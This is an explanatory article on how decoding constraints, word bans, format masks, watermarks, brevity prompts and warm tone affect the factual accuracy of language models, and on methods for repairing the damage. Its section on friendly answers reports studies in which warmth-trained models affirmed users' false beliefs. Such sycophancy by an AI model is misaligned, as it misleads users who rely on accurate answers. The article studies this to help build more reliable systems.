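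Human guessers' success rates put the methods in much the same order. They identified 38.1% of the words described under decoding bans, 31.0% under steering and 23.4% under the prompt. The samples were small, with about 60 descriptions each for the prompt and the decoding bans and about 30 for steering, so the gap between decoding bans and the prompt is suggestive but falls just short of ordinary statistical significance. People guessed 85% of the words that other people had described in writing, so the models' descriptions were poor under every method.

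Blocking tokens in advance worked about as well as backtracking, but it blocked far more tokens than necessary. The card for "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, forbids the phrase "per la miseria". The software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden roots and blocked 2,171 tokens, including "larghezza" ("width"). It blocked an average of 469 tokens per card. Gemma has a vocabulary of 262,145 tokens, so it usually still had enough words for a description, though a technical document might need a blocked word.

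Some descriptions were fluent but unrelated to the target. Gemma 3 4B described "semolino" (semolina) as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear, under a decoding ban, and as a hard bump on the skin with steering. Annotators flagged 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate, but the bans may not have caused all of them, because a model this small might be unable to define "semolino" even without a ban.

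### Why "do not use the word X" fails

Models often break instructions not to use a particular word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied why this happens in Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is". The model had to answer in one word, first freely and then with an instruction not to use the expected word.

The main predictor of failure was P, the probability that the model gave the forbidden word without the ban. Across 40,000 answers, the chance of breaking the rule was roughly

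1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P)).

This gives 5% when P is near zero and 45% when P is near one. In the data, the model broke the rule in 5% of answers when P was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Rana found that when a model writes a word it was told to avoid, the instruction has usually lowered the word's probability too little. When P was at least 0.8, the instruction reduced the probability by 0.90 on average in successes and by only 0.19 in failures. A popular explanation is that naming a word makes the model more likely to write it, but the instruction raised the word's probability in only 27% of failures, and in 13% of successes. Successes and failures diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where some components pushed towards the expected word more strongly in failures and others suppressed it less.

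An answer that breaks a word ban can be more accurate than one that obeys it. One of Rana's prompts is "Water freezes at zero degrees", with "Celsius" forbidden. A model could obey the ban and stay correct by writing "Centigrade", but it could also obey by writing "Fahrenheit", which is false. Rana checked only whether the forbidden word appeared, so the 56% of answers that obeyed the strongest bans may include many false ones.

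The one-word limit also makes this test unusually hard. When allowed 30 words in Taboo, Gemma followed the instruction on 91.2% of cards, while gpt-oss followed it on 72.2% without reasoning and 97.4% with reasoning. Planning probably helps a model find a sentence that doesn't need the forbidden word, but the reasoning runs also used a repetition penalty, which may explain part of the difference.

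Banning a style by name can leave similar wording untouched. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, ran a chatbot companion for nine colleagues and instructed it to avoid poetic expressions. It mostly avoided the expressions the instructions named, but its unprompted messages used words about sounds and other sensations roughly twice as often as the participants did. The study didn't test a version without the ban, so it can't show whether the ban pushed the chatbot towards these words or failed to cover them.

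### Short and simple answers

Asking for a short answer can make a model more likely to accept a false premise. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish, comparing neutral system prompts with ones that asked for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". It used several versions of each prompt, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote.

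Some of the questions came from satirical articles and misleading forum posts. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one answer named Italy and invented a secret agreement between the Italian and French governments. Asking for short answers made models worse at resisting this kind of misinformation. The effect was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models, and performance fell by up to 20%.

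Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. That can't be the whole reason, because "No country has such a plan" is six words long. A request for brevity may also make the model respond as if the question had a simple answer, such as the name of a country. If so, a system prompt could ask for short answers and tell the model to correct any false premise first.

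A short answer to "What is the capital of France?" can be as accurate as a long one, and six of the models showed no significant effect from brevity even on the misleading questions. These results therefore don't show that brevity makes every answer less accurate.

There is much less evidence on simple language, but simplifying a text can remove important exceptions. Suppose a leaflet says "Take once weekly unless you have severe kidney disease." Shortening this to "Take this once a week" makes it easier to read but wrong for some patients. "Take this once a week. If you have serious kidney problems, do not take it" is also simple, and it keeps the exception. The version without the exception would get a better readability score, so anyone testing a plain-language rule needs to check whether the text keeps its exceptions.

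### Friendly answers

Training a model to sound friendly can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had replies from real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep the same content. They trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the new replies and compared each with its original version.

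The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

The researchers' explanation is that people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns warm language from human writing may learn to do the same. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example. Most models correctly dismiss the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warmer model called coughing "an interesting response".

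Training on any new set of replies might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This makes warmth the most likely cause of the warm models' extra errors, though the warm rewrites may also have softened some corrections. If so, the models learned weaker content as well as a friendlier tone.

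The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, down from 877 originally, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The cold models' replies were also concise, so a short style doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

A company could easily miss this loss, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that one small model scored lower on general knowledge. Such tests rarely include upset or mistaken users, who are common in customer support.

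Most companies set the tone in the prompt rather than through training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this approach on two of the models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the same study. The losses in reliability were smaller and less consistent than with training, but when users stated a false belief, errors still rose by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for the other.

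### Does a format make models less accurate?

A format such as JSON should change only how an answer looks. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes the answer worse, mainly because they have compared different things. A format rule can affect the answer through the request in the prompt, through the mask that blocks tokens that would break the format, or through how much room the format leaves for reasoning.

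Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They gave models problems in mathematics, science and logic with no format requested, with a request for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and with the same request plus a mask that made violations impossible.

All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The mask made the output far more reliable for software, raising the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but overall accuracy was 57.3% without the mask and 55.7% with it. Without any format, accuracy was 61.5%.

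Part of the reason seems to be length. When a format was required, 71% of answers were shorter than those written without one, and the median answer lost 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often when the length changed most. Asking for a format can therefore unintentionally reduce how much working the model writes out. This also supports the simpler explanation of the earlier algebra example, that the model answered 27 because it had no room to finish its working.

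When the models wrote directly in LaTeX, a judge's scores for the quality of their writing also fell, by 4.8 to 15.7 points. Lee and colleagues removed the LaTeX commands and had the judge grade the plain text, but the scores hardly changed, so the markup alone didn't explain the drop.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average when asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 5.2 points lower. On logic puzzles, a template with a separate space for reasoning seems to have helped two of the newer models work more systematically.

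In one exception, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59.4 points when a mask forced it to use XML. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. This didn't happen with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on structured output covered JSON but not other formats.

Nguyen and colleagues got more favourable results for masks when they tested eleven open-weight models, with masking matching or improving accuracy as long as the prompt and expected format stayed the same. They argue that earlier studies often compared a masked model with one that had a different prompt or expected format.

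Masking provably never makes a permitted text less likely, including the correct answer if it is permitted. But the proof assumes that the model's reasoning is already fixed, so a format that shortens or disrupts the reasoning can still reduce accuracy, even when the correct answer is permitted.

Differences in scoring explain much of the remaining disagreement. Lee and colleagues tried to recover a correct answer from broken JSON, while Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. On school mathematics, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when asked for JSON and 86.7% when a mask enforced it. This gap reflects formatting rather than mathematical ability, since only 0.2% of the model's answers met the required format without the mask. Even valid JSON inside code-block markers counted as a failure. Lenient scoring is better for finding out whether a format affects reasoning, and strict scoring is better for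 finding out whether a product will work.

Some of the masks that Nguyen and colleagues tested improved accuracy by up to 17.4 points because they contained information about the correct answer, which a house style or file format normally doesn't. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. One model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". With a mask that allowed exactly four letters, it wrote "aady".

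### Valid forms with wrong answers

Very small models can produce valid JSON that contains the wrong answer. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, on simple problems such as arithmetic and tracking who holds an object. One version of the test asked for JSON in the prompt, and the other used a mask that let the model output only a JSON object with the answer.

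| Result | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in valid JSON | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in valid JSON | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The software received almost as many usable correct answers with the mask as without it, but the mask changed how the wrong answers looked. Without it, many came in broken JSON, which the software would reject. Like a refusal, broken JSON at least shows that something went wrong. With the mask, nearly all the wrong answers looked valid.

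Two Qwen models lost accuracy under the mask, while SmolLM2 gained because it was so bad at writing JSON without help. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%, which again suggests that the answer-only format left no room for intermediate steps.

Ray's most alarming result was on a calendar task, where the mask reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%, even though both versions produced valid JSON every time. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked one for 180 minutes. Ray concludes that strict formats use up capacity that small models need to solve the problem.

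That explanation doesn't fit the calendar result well. A mask can't change the output if it permits everything the model would have written. The answers without the mask were already valid, so unless the prompts or settings also differed, the mask must have blocked something the validity check accepted, such as a different order of fields or different spacing. Nearly all the errors were also in the meeting's duration, while a general loss of capacity should have caused mistakes in names, dates and times too. The result is a good reason to test the exact schema and software a product uses, but weak evidence that JSON reduces small models' capacity to follow a user's request.

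The three studies reach different conclusions but agree that a model can lose accuracy when it has to reason inside a format or has no room to reason. Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B solved 63.4% of school mathematics problems when it reasoned inside JSON and 75.8% when it reasoned freely and put only the answer in JSON. The gap was only two points for the larger Qwen3.5 9B. All three studies also report better results, for at least some models, when the model works out the answer before formatting it. None of them supports using the share of valid outputs as a measure of accuracy.

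### Content or layout

A rule affects only how an answer is presented if it permits every correct answer and leaves the model enough room to work one out. Requiring an opening bracket meets this standard, and so does banning "delve", because "look into" can usually replace it. A ban on naming competitors does not, because a bank's name has no synonym. If a customer asks which bank issued their card and the answer is a competitor, a chatbot under this ban should decline to answer rather than name the wrong bank.

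A form can restrict content without appearing to. For example, if a pharmacy's software asks whether a leaflet allows alcohol and accepts only "yes" or "no", either answer misreports a leaflet that doesn't mention alcohol. A date field that requires a day causes the same problem when the source says only "in May". Adding a "not stated" option to the first field and letting the second accept a month without a day would make both affect only layout.

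The effect of a length limit depends on what the answer has to include. A five-word limit may force the model to give a dose without its exceptions, when fifty words may be plenty for both. Repetition penalties affect the content of almost any factual text that repeats a name or term, so a company that needs one to stop the model from getting stuck in loops should keep it weak and test it on long documents.

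Tone is harder to classify because a friendly sentence can state any fact. For example, "I'm sorry you're having a hard time, but the Earth isn't flat" is warm and correct. The warm models still made more mistakes, because training or prompting changed which answers they were likely to give. A company can find problems with a form by reading its fields, but it has to test the model's answers to find the effect of a tone.

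## Ways to meet a constraint without changing the meaning

A constraint distorts meaning most when it changes a word that the facts depend on, or when it takes effect partway through a sentence that the model can then no longer finish correctly. Developers can often avoid both problems by changing where or when the software applies the rule. This usually takes extra computation, and some passages have no safe rewording.

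### Keep the rule away from the facts

The most direct way to repair a watermark is to exempt facts from it. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* tested a version in which software lists the names, dates, numbers and identifiers in the source document before the model starts writing. The watermark then applies to every token that isn't on the list.

Another repair targets prefix drift. When the model computes how much attention to give each token in the document, the software adds a bonus for tokens that carry facts. The researchers used separate data to set the bonus, aiming to return attention to the level it would have without a watermark.

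Exempting tokens can weaken a watermark, so the researchers readjusted its strength until the detector caught the same share of texts as before. These are the net losses of accuracy for the KGW watermark on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detectability | KGW | Factual tokens exempt | Attention restored as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 12.9% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 98% | 22.3% | 8.7% | 6.3% |

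At 90% detectability, the two repairs together removed 93% of the loss and slowed the model from 1.48 tokens a second to 1.46. DeCoRe, a general method for reducing hallucination, cut the loss to 3.2% but slowed the model to 1.10. At 98% detectability, the repairs removed only 72% of the loss.

Protecting individual tokens can't undo earlier drift, as one of the failures shows. A document gave a patient's glucose range, a peak of 210 mg/dL and a night-time low of 78. With both repairs switched on, the model reported the range correctly but then wrote "Specific value was not listed." The software would have protected 210 and 78, but the model had already started a sentence where neither number fit. The errors left after token protection grew with the length of the answer, so answers that give their facts early should be less affected.

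A developer who copies this method needs to choose the exempt tokens carefully, because the paper's formula removes the watermark's influence only from those tokens. In the earlier example of a meeting on May 12, the model gave "12" a probability of 0.70. If "12" is the only exempt date, the wrong dates can still receive the watermark's bonus, but "12" can't. With a bonus of 2 and half of all tokens on the green list, the probability of "12" would average 0.42, compared with 0.62 under the ordinary watermark.

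The method did much better than that in the experiments, perhaps because the most likely wrong answers were other numbers from the same document, which were also on the list. It would be safer to turn off the watermark for every candidate whenever the model's first choice is a listed fact. The probability of "12" would then stay at 0.70.

Both repairs need a document to collect the facts from. The attention bonus also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have.

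A copying filter can use the same idea by exempting names and numbers and breaking the copied run at the next ordinary word. The model could then write "Take 10 mg once weekly" and change whatever follows. This makes copied runs slightly longer, which hardly matters for a dose, but it might let through a whole protected list of names or prices, so the exemption needs a limit.

### Settle the answer before the form

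If a rule concerns layout, the model can work out the answer first and then fit it to the form. Reddy and colleagues call their version draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model answers without the mask, then receives the question again with its draft and writes the final answer under the mask. The mask still forbids the same tokens, but the draft changes the model's probabilities. In the algebra problem that the masked model had answered with 27, the draft raised the probability of the correct answer, 14, to almost 1.

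On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, drafting first raised the score of Llama 3.2 1B from 15.2% to 39.0%, counting only correct answers in valid JSON. Qwen 2.5 14B had less to gain and went from 86.4% to 95.2%. For MATH-500, a harder set, Reddy and colleagues also measured how often the models were right with no format at all:

| Model | Free answer | JSON enforced | Draft first, then JSON enforced |
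|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Drafting recovered about three quarters of the loss for the two smallest models but only a third for the 7B model. The 7B model still scored 18.6 points below its free answers, a large gap for a step that only has to copy an answer into a form.

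Reddy and colleagues argue that a draft helps because it makes the required brackets and field names more probable, so the mask has less to change. They found that asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and that adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues found instead that the request lowered scores more than the mask did. Differences between the forms probably explain much of the disagreement. The example that Reddy and colleagues print has a single field for the final answer, so the mask leaves no room for working, while Lee and colleagues' forms include a field for reasoning. If this explanation is right, the draft helps mainly because it gives the model room to reason before answering.

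Lee and colleagues tested splitting answering and formatting into two separate calls to the model. The first call asked the question without mentioning a format, and the second asked the model to reformat its answer. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly reduced it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden draft within a single call improved 43 combinations but made 11 worse. Two calls use roughly twice as many tokens.

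The reformatted answers were sometimes more accurate than the free ones, by about seven points for Qwen3 8B on graduate-level science questions. Either the scoring program missed some correct answers in the free text, or the second call changed some answers when it was only supposed to reformat them. Developers should compare the final answer with the draft, even if the changes are usually improvements.

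Drafting first may also help with summaries. A model judge preferred Reddy and colleagues' draft-first summaries to directly masked ones about 80% of the time on each of faithfulness, coverage and overall quality. The three rates were so similar that the judge may have been making the same overall judgment each time.

If a model's draft recites a protected leaflet, those sentences are in its context when it writes the final answer, which makes it more likely to use wording that a copying filter will block. A list of facts makes a better draft. For example, "Dose: 10 mg. Frequency: one day in seven" gives the information the patient needs without repeating the leaflet's sentences.

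### Choose among finished answers

Some constraints affect each answer at random, so one attempt may contain an error that another avoids. Verma and colleagues used this variation to repair watermarked models with a method called alignment resampling. The model writes two to four watermarked answers to the same question, and a reward model scores them roughly as human raters would. The method keeps the answer with the highest score.

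With four answers to choose from, every model matched or beat its unwatermarked score on TruthfulQA. Choosing between two answers hardly affected detection. The detector missed 6.4% of Llama's KGW-watermarked texts, down from 6.5%, and 7.6% of Qwen 2.5 14B's, up from 6.1%.

The comparison favors the method because the unwatermarked model had only one attempt at each question. Choosing the best of four would probably have improved its answers too. The result shows that a company can recover the quality lost to the watermark, but doing so takes extra computation.

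Each additional answer helps less than the one before. If the rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, Verma and colleagues estimate that choosing the best of n answers raises the average reward by

σ × √(log n / (π log 2)).

This gives a gain of 0.56σ for two answers, 0.80σ for four and 1.13σ for sixteen, so it takes sixteen answers to double the gain from two.

How well the method works depends on the judge that chooses the answer. Verma and colleagues found that picking the answer with the lowest perplexity worked no better than picking at random. A reward model that isn't given the leaflet may also score a fluent answer with the wrong dose higher than a correct one, so a product that reports facts needs a judge that compares each answer with the source.

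Resampling also works only if the answers differ. The Gumbel-Max watermark always gives the same answer for a given prompt and key, so Verma and colleagues added randomness to it. The added randomness removed the guarantee that the watermark preserves the model's probabilities on average.

### Go back to an earlier word

When only one phrase breaks a rule, backtracking is less wasteful than writing several complete answers, because the model keeps the text before the phrase and tries again from there.

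In the "New York" example, masking raised the false "New Haven" from 4% to 80%. If the software instead returns to the start of the phrase and bans "New" at that position, every text that would have contained "New York" contains "the city" instead, giving 96% "the city" and 4% "New Haven". This is 1.51 nats from the original distribution, compared with 2.40 for masking and a minimum of 1.43 for any method that avoids "New York".

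Backtracking also repaired most of the damage from the vowel ban. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) found backtracking more accurate than ordinary sampling at various settings, and than writing several candidate blocks and keeping the best.

Software that returns to the start of a banned phrase sometimes has to go back further. If "New York" is banned and the model has already written "The largest city in the United States is", any other city it names will be wrong. The software would have to return to the start of the sentence so that the model could describe the city or leave it out.

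A softer ban can help when a text sometimes needs the banned word. For example, a product that uses the Antislop sampler from Paech and colleagues can discourage "tapestry" in general but still write an essay about tapestries when a user asks for one. This suits a style rule, but a company that must never output a protected passage can't rely on it. The sampler's backtracking also takes time, especially with a long list of banned phrases.

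### Carry several drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo comes closer to conditioning on the whole text. It writes many drafts in parallel and favours the ones that the rule has distorted least. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe a loop that runs at every token:

1. Extend each draft by one token, using the ordinary mask.
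2. Multiply the draft's weight by the feasible mass at that step. If another program is checking the draft, multiply by its score too.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights. Drafts with high weights may appear several times, while those with low weights tend to disappear.

Suppose ten drafts begin "She moved to", and "New York" is banned. On average, eight continue with "New" and two with "the city". The mask then forces the eight to write "Haven". The allowed words at that step had a total probability of 0.05, so each of the eight gets a weight of 0.05, while the other two keep a weight of 1. "New Haven" therefore has a total weight of 0.4 out of 2.4, or 17%, the same share it has under conditioning.

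The correction can only choose among existing drafts. With ten drafts, there is an 11% chance that all of them start with "New", which leaves no better ending to choose.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on computer code, database queries, planning goals and molecules, with ten drafts per problem. On database queries, the mask alone gave 55.9% accuracy, and correcting the weights raised this to 59.7%. The same correction raised the average score for molecules from 0.19 to 0.23 but made no significant difference on planning goals.

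The complete method had much larger effects, such as an increase from 8.6% to 41.9% on planning goals, but most of that came from extra checks that tested whether the output worked. A ban on certain words doesn't test this, so the gain from correcting the weights is a better guide to what a company could expect when it uses this method to enforce a wording rule. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort ordinary prose more than it distorted their tasks, in which case there would be more distortion to correct.

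Long texts need more care because the distortions add up. The number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the conditioned distribution and the masked one. This divergence is about 0.93 nats for the "New York" example, so a text with twenty independent choices like that one would need on the order of 100 million drafts if the software weighed them only at the end. Redrawing along the way avoids much of this waste because it removes poor drafts early.

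Better estimates of which tokens will lead to a permitted ending also reduce the number of drafts needed. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* trains a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model and calculates these estimates from it. The method approached the conditioned distribution with significantly fewer drafts than ordinary masking needed. The estimates are only as accurate as the simpler model's imitation. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, describe existing methods for rules of this kind as either distorting the distribution or sacrificing efficiency.

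The method also works on everyday English. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*, wanted a language tutor to use particular constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". A quick check favours unfinished replies that contain "enjoy", then a full grammatical analysis tests the finished reply. With this method, a model with half a billion parameters used the right construction in 98% of replies, up from 58%. A model 140 times larger reached 91% with a detailed prompt instead.

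McCurdy and colleagues also combined the grammar rule with a list of words that learners at that level know, which is close to what a company needs for a house style. However, the study scored the replies on grammar, relevance and general quality, and a tutor chatting about hobbies makes few factual claims.

### Check the rewrite against the original

When a rule requires new wording for a whole passage, software has to compare the finished rewrite with the original. BloomScrub's loop checks only whether copied text remains, so an answer can pass after losing a name or reversing a claim. A safer loop would work as follows:

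1. Before rewriting, list every name, date and quantity in the original, along with what it refers to. Include negations, conditions and words such as "must" and "may".
2. Mark the established terms that have to stay, such as "random forest" or a term that a contract defines.
3. After rewriting, look for each item on the list. Then check the other way round, that every claim in the rewrite has support in the original.
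4. If something is missing or wrong, rewrite again from the original, not from the failed rewrite.
5. After a set number of failures, stop rewriting and quote the passage, link to it or decline.

Step 2 would have prevented most tortured phrases. A writer can still make a text easier to read by adding an explanation beside a protected term instead of replacing the term.

The limit in step 5 matters because no checker is perfect. Suppose a checker catches 80% of damaged rewrites and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. On an easy passage, where one rewrite in ten is damaged, 2% of all rewrites are damaged but pass and 81% are good and pass, so only 2.4% of the released answers are damaged. The checker rejects 17% of rewrites, slightly more than half of them good, so the main drawback is extra work.

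On a hard passage, the same checker can let through more damaged rewrites than good ones. If nine rewrites in ten are damaged, 18% of all rewrites are damaged but pass, and only 9% are good and pass. Software that keeps trying until something passes will then release a damaged rewrite two times out of three. Several rejections in a row suggest that the passage may be too hard to rewrite, so the software should stop.

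These percentages are invented, and a company would have to measure how well its own checker catches planted errors. An embedding similarity score would be a poor choice for step 3, because Frias found that such scores failed to detect reversed instructions.

### Quote, link or decline

If no rewording preserves the meaning, a short exact quotation may be safe. A filter that blocks every copied run of five words would block the quotation too, so the rule needs an exception for brief quotations with a named source. The quoted words should come straight from the document. The model can mark the sentence to quote, and ordinary software can paste it in after the model has finished writing, so neither the watermark nor the filter can alter it.

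For a longer passage, the chatbot may need to give a link. If the reader can't open the source, the chatbot may have to decline the request. In either case, it should tell the reader what is missing.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to being more transparent when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, for example through system messages or because of local laws. It encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require it. Even if OpenAI publishes its general rules, a user can't tell from them whether one has changed a particular answer.

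*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a copyright rule in an earlier version of the document. Under that rule, the assistant was to respect creators' rights while still trying to be helpful, with song lyrics and a paywalled article given as examples. The assistant could do both by declining to recite a song but explaining what it is about.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It shouldn't give a deliberately worse answer while implying that this is its best. Claude doesn't have to explain why it is declining, but it should be open about not helping.

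Under this principle, a model that may not give a dosing schedule should note in its answer that the schedule has been left out. "Take 10 mg as your doctor has directed" would hide the omission. But the model can disclose an omission only if it has information about it. When a decoding filter blocks "weekly", the model continues from whatever word the filter allowed, and nothing in the text shows that a word was blocked. The filter therefore has to record the change and either add a notice or send the answer back for checking.

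The case for disclosure is that a patient who knows the schedule is missing can look it up. Guidelines like these don't show that disclosure helps readers, and none of the studies of MemFree, BloomScrub and SynthID tested this by showing readers a notice and measuring what they did next.

The argument for a notice is much stronger when the notice is specific. A general notice such as "Some wording may have been changed" would appear on both correct and incorrect answers, so it gives the reader no reason to check one more than another. From "I can't reproduce the dosing schedule; it is in section 3 of the leaflet", the reader learns what is missing and where to find it. A company could test this by giving some users the specific notice, some the general one and some no notice, then asking all of them for the dose.

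### One paragraph with a dose, a term and a quotation

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has to summarise this imaginary article:

> Adults take 10 mg once weekly. Patients whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min must not take the drug. "We saw no extra benefit at 20 mg," said Dr Lena Moor, who led the trial.

Creatinine clearance is a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood. The chatbot's output carries a watermark, and a filter blocks any run of five words from the article. A careless system might make these changes:

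| Article | Careless rewrite | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg once weekly | 10 mg once daily | Seven times the dose |
| creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min | creatinine removal is under 30 | Wrong term, missing unit |
| must not take | should avoid | A prohibition becomes advice |
| "We saw no extra benefit at 20 mg" | "Higher doses gave no added benefit" | Invented words in quotation marks, and a broader claim |

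To avoid changing the meaning, the software first lists the facts: the dose, how often adults take it, the kidney limit, the prohibition, and what Moor said about 20 mg. It marks "creatinine clearance" as a term to keep. The list has to include "once weekly", which a search for digits would miss.

The model then writes from the list, with the watermark switched off wherever a listed fact is due. Its first attempt at the second sentence is "Anyone with a creatinine clearance under 30 mL/min must not take it." This is accurate, but "30 mL/min must not take" is a run of five words from the article. A token filter would block "take" and might leave the patient with "must not exceed". Going back to the start of the sentence gives the model room to express the same prohibition differently:

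> The adult dose is 10 mg, taken on one day each week. Nobody whose creatinine clearance is under 30 mL/min may take the drug. Creatinine clearance measures how well the kidneys filter blood. Dr Lena Moor, who led the trial, reported no extra benefit from 20 mg.

Every item on the list is there, and no run of five words matches the article. The explanation of creatinine clearance is new, so the check for unsupported claims will flag it. The company can approve that sentence once and store it with the term.

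Moor's remark is now indirect speech, which is fine for a summary. If the user asks for her exact words, the filter will block them because the quotation is eight words long. If the system has an exception for short quotations, software can paste the sentence from the article and attribute it to Moor. Otherwise, the chatbot should answer, "I can't quote Dr Moor directly here, but her statement is in the last sentence of the article", and link to the article.
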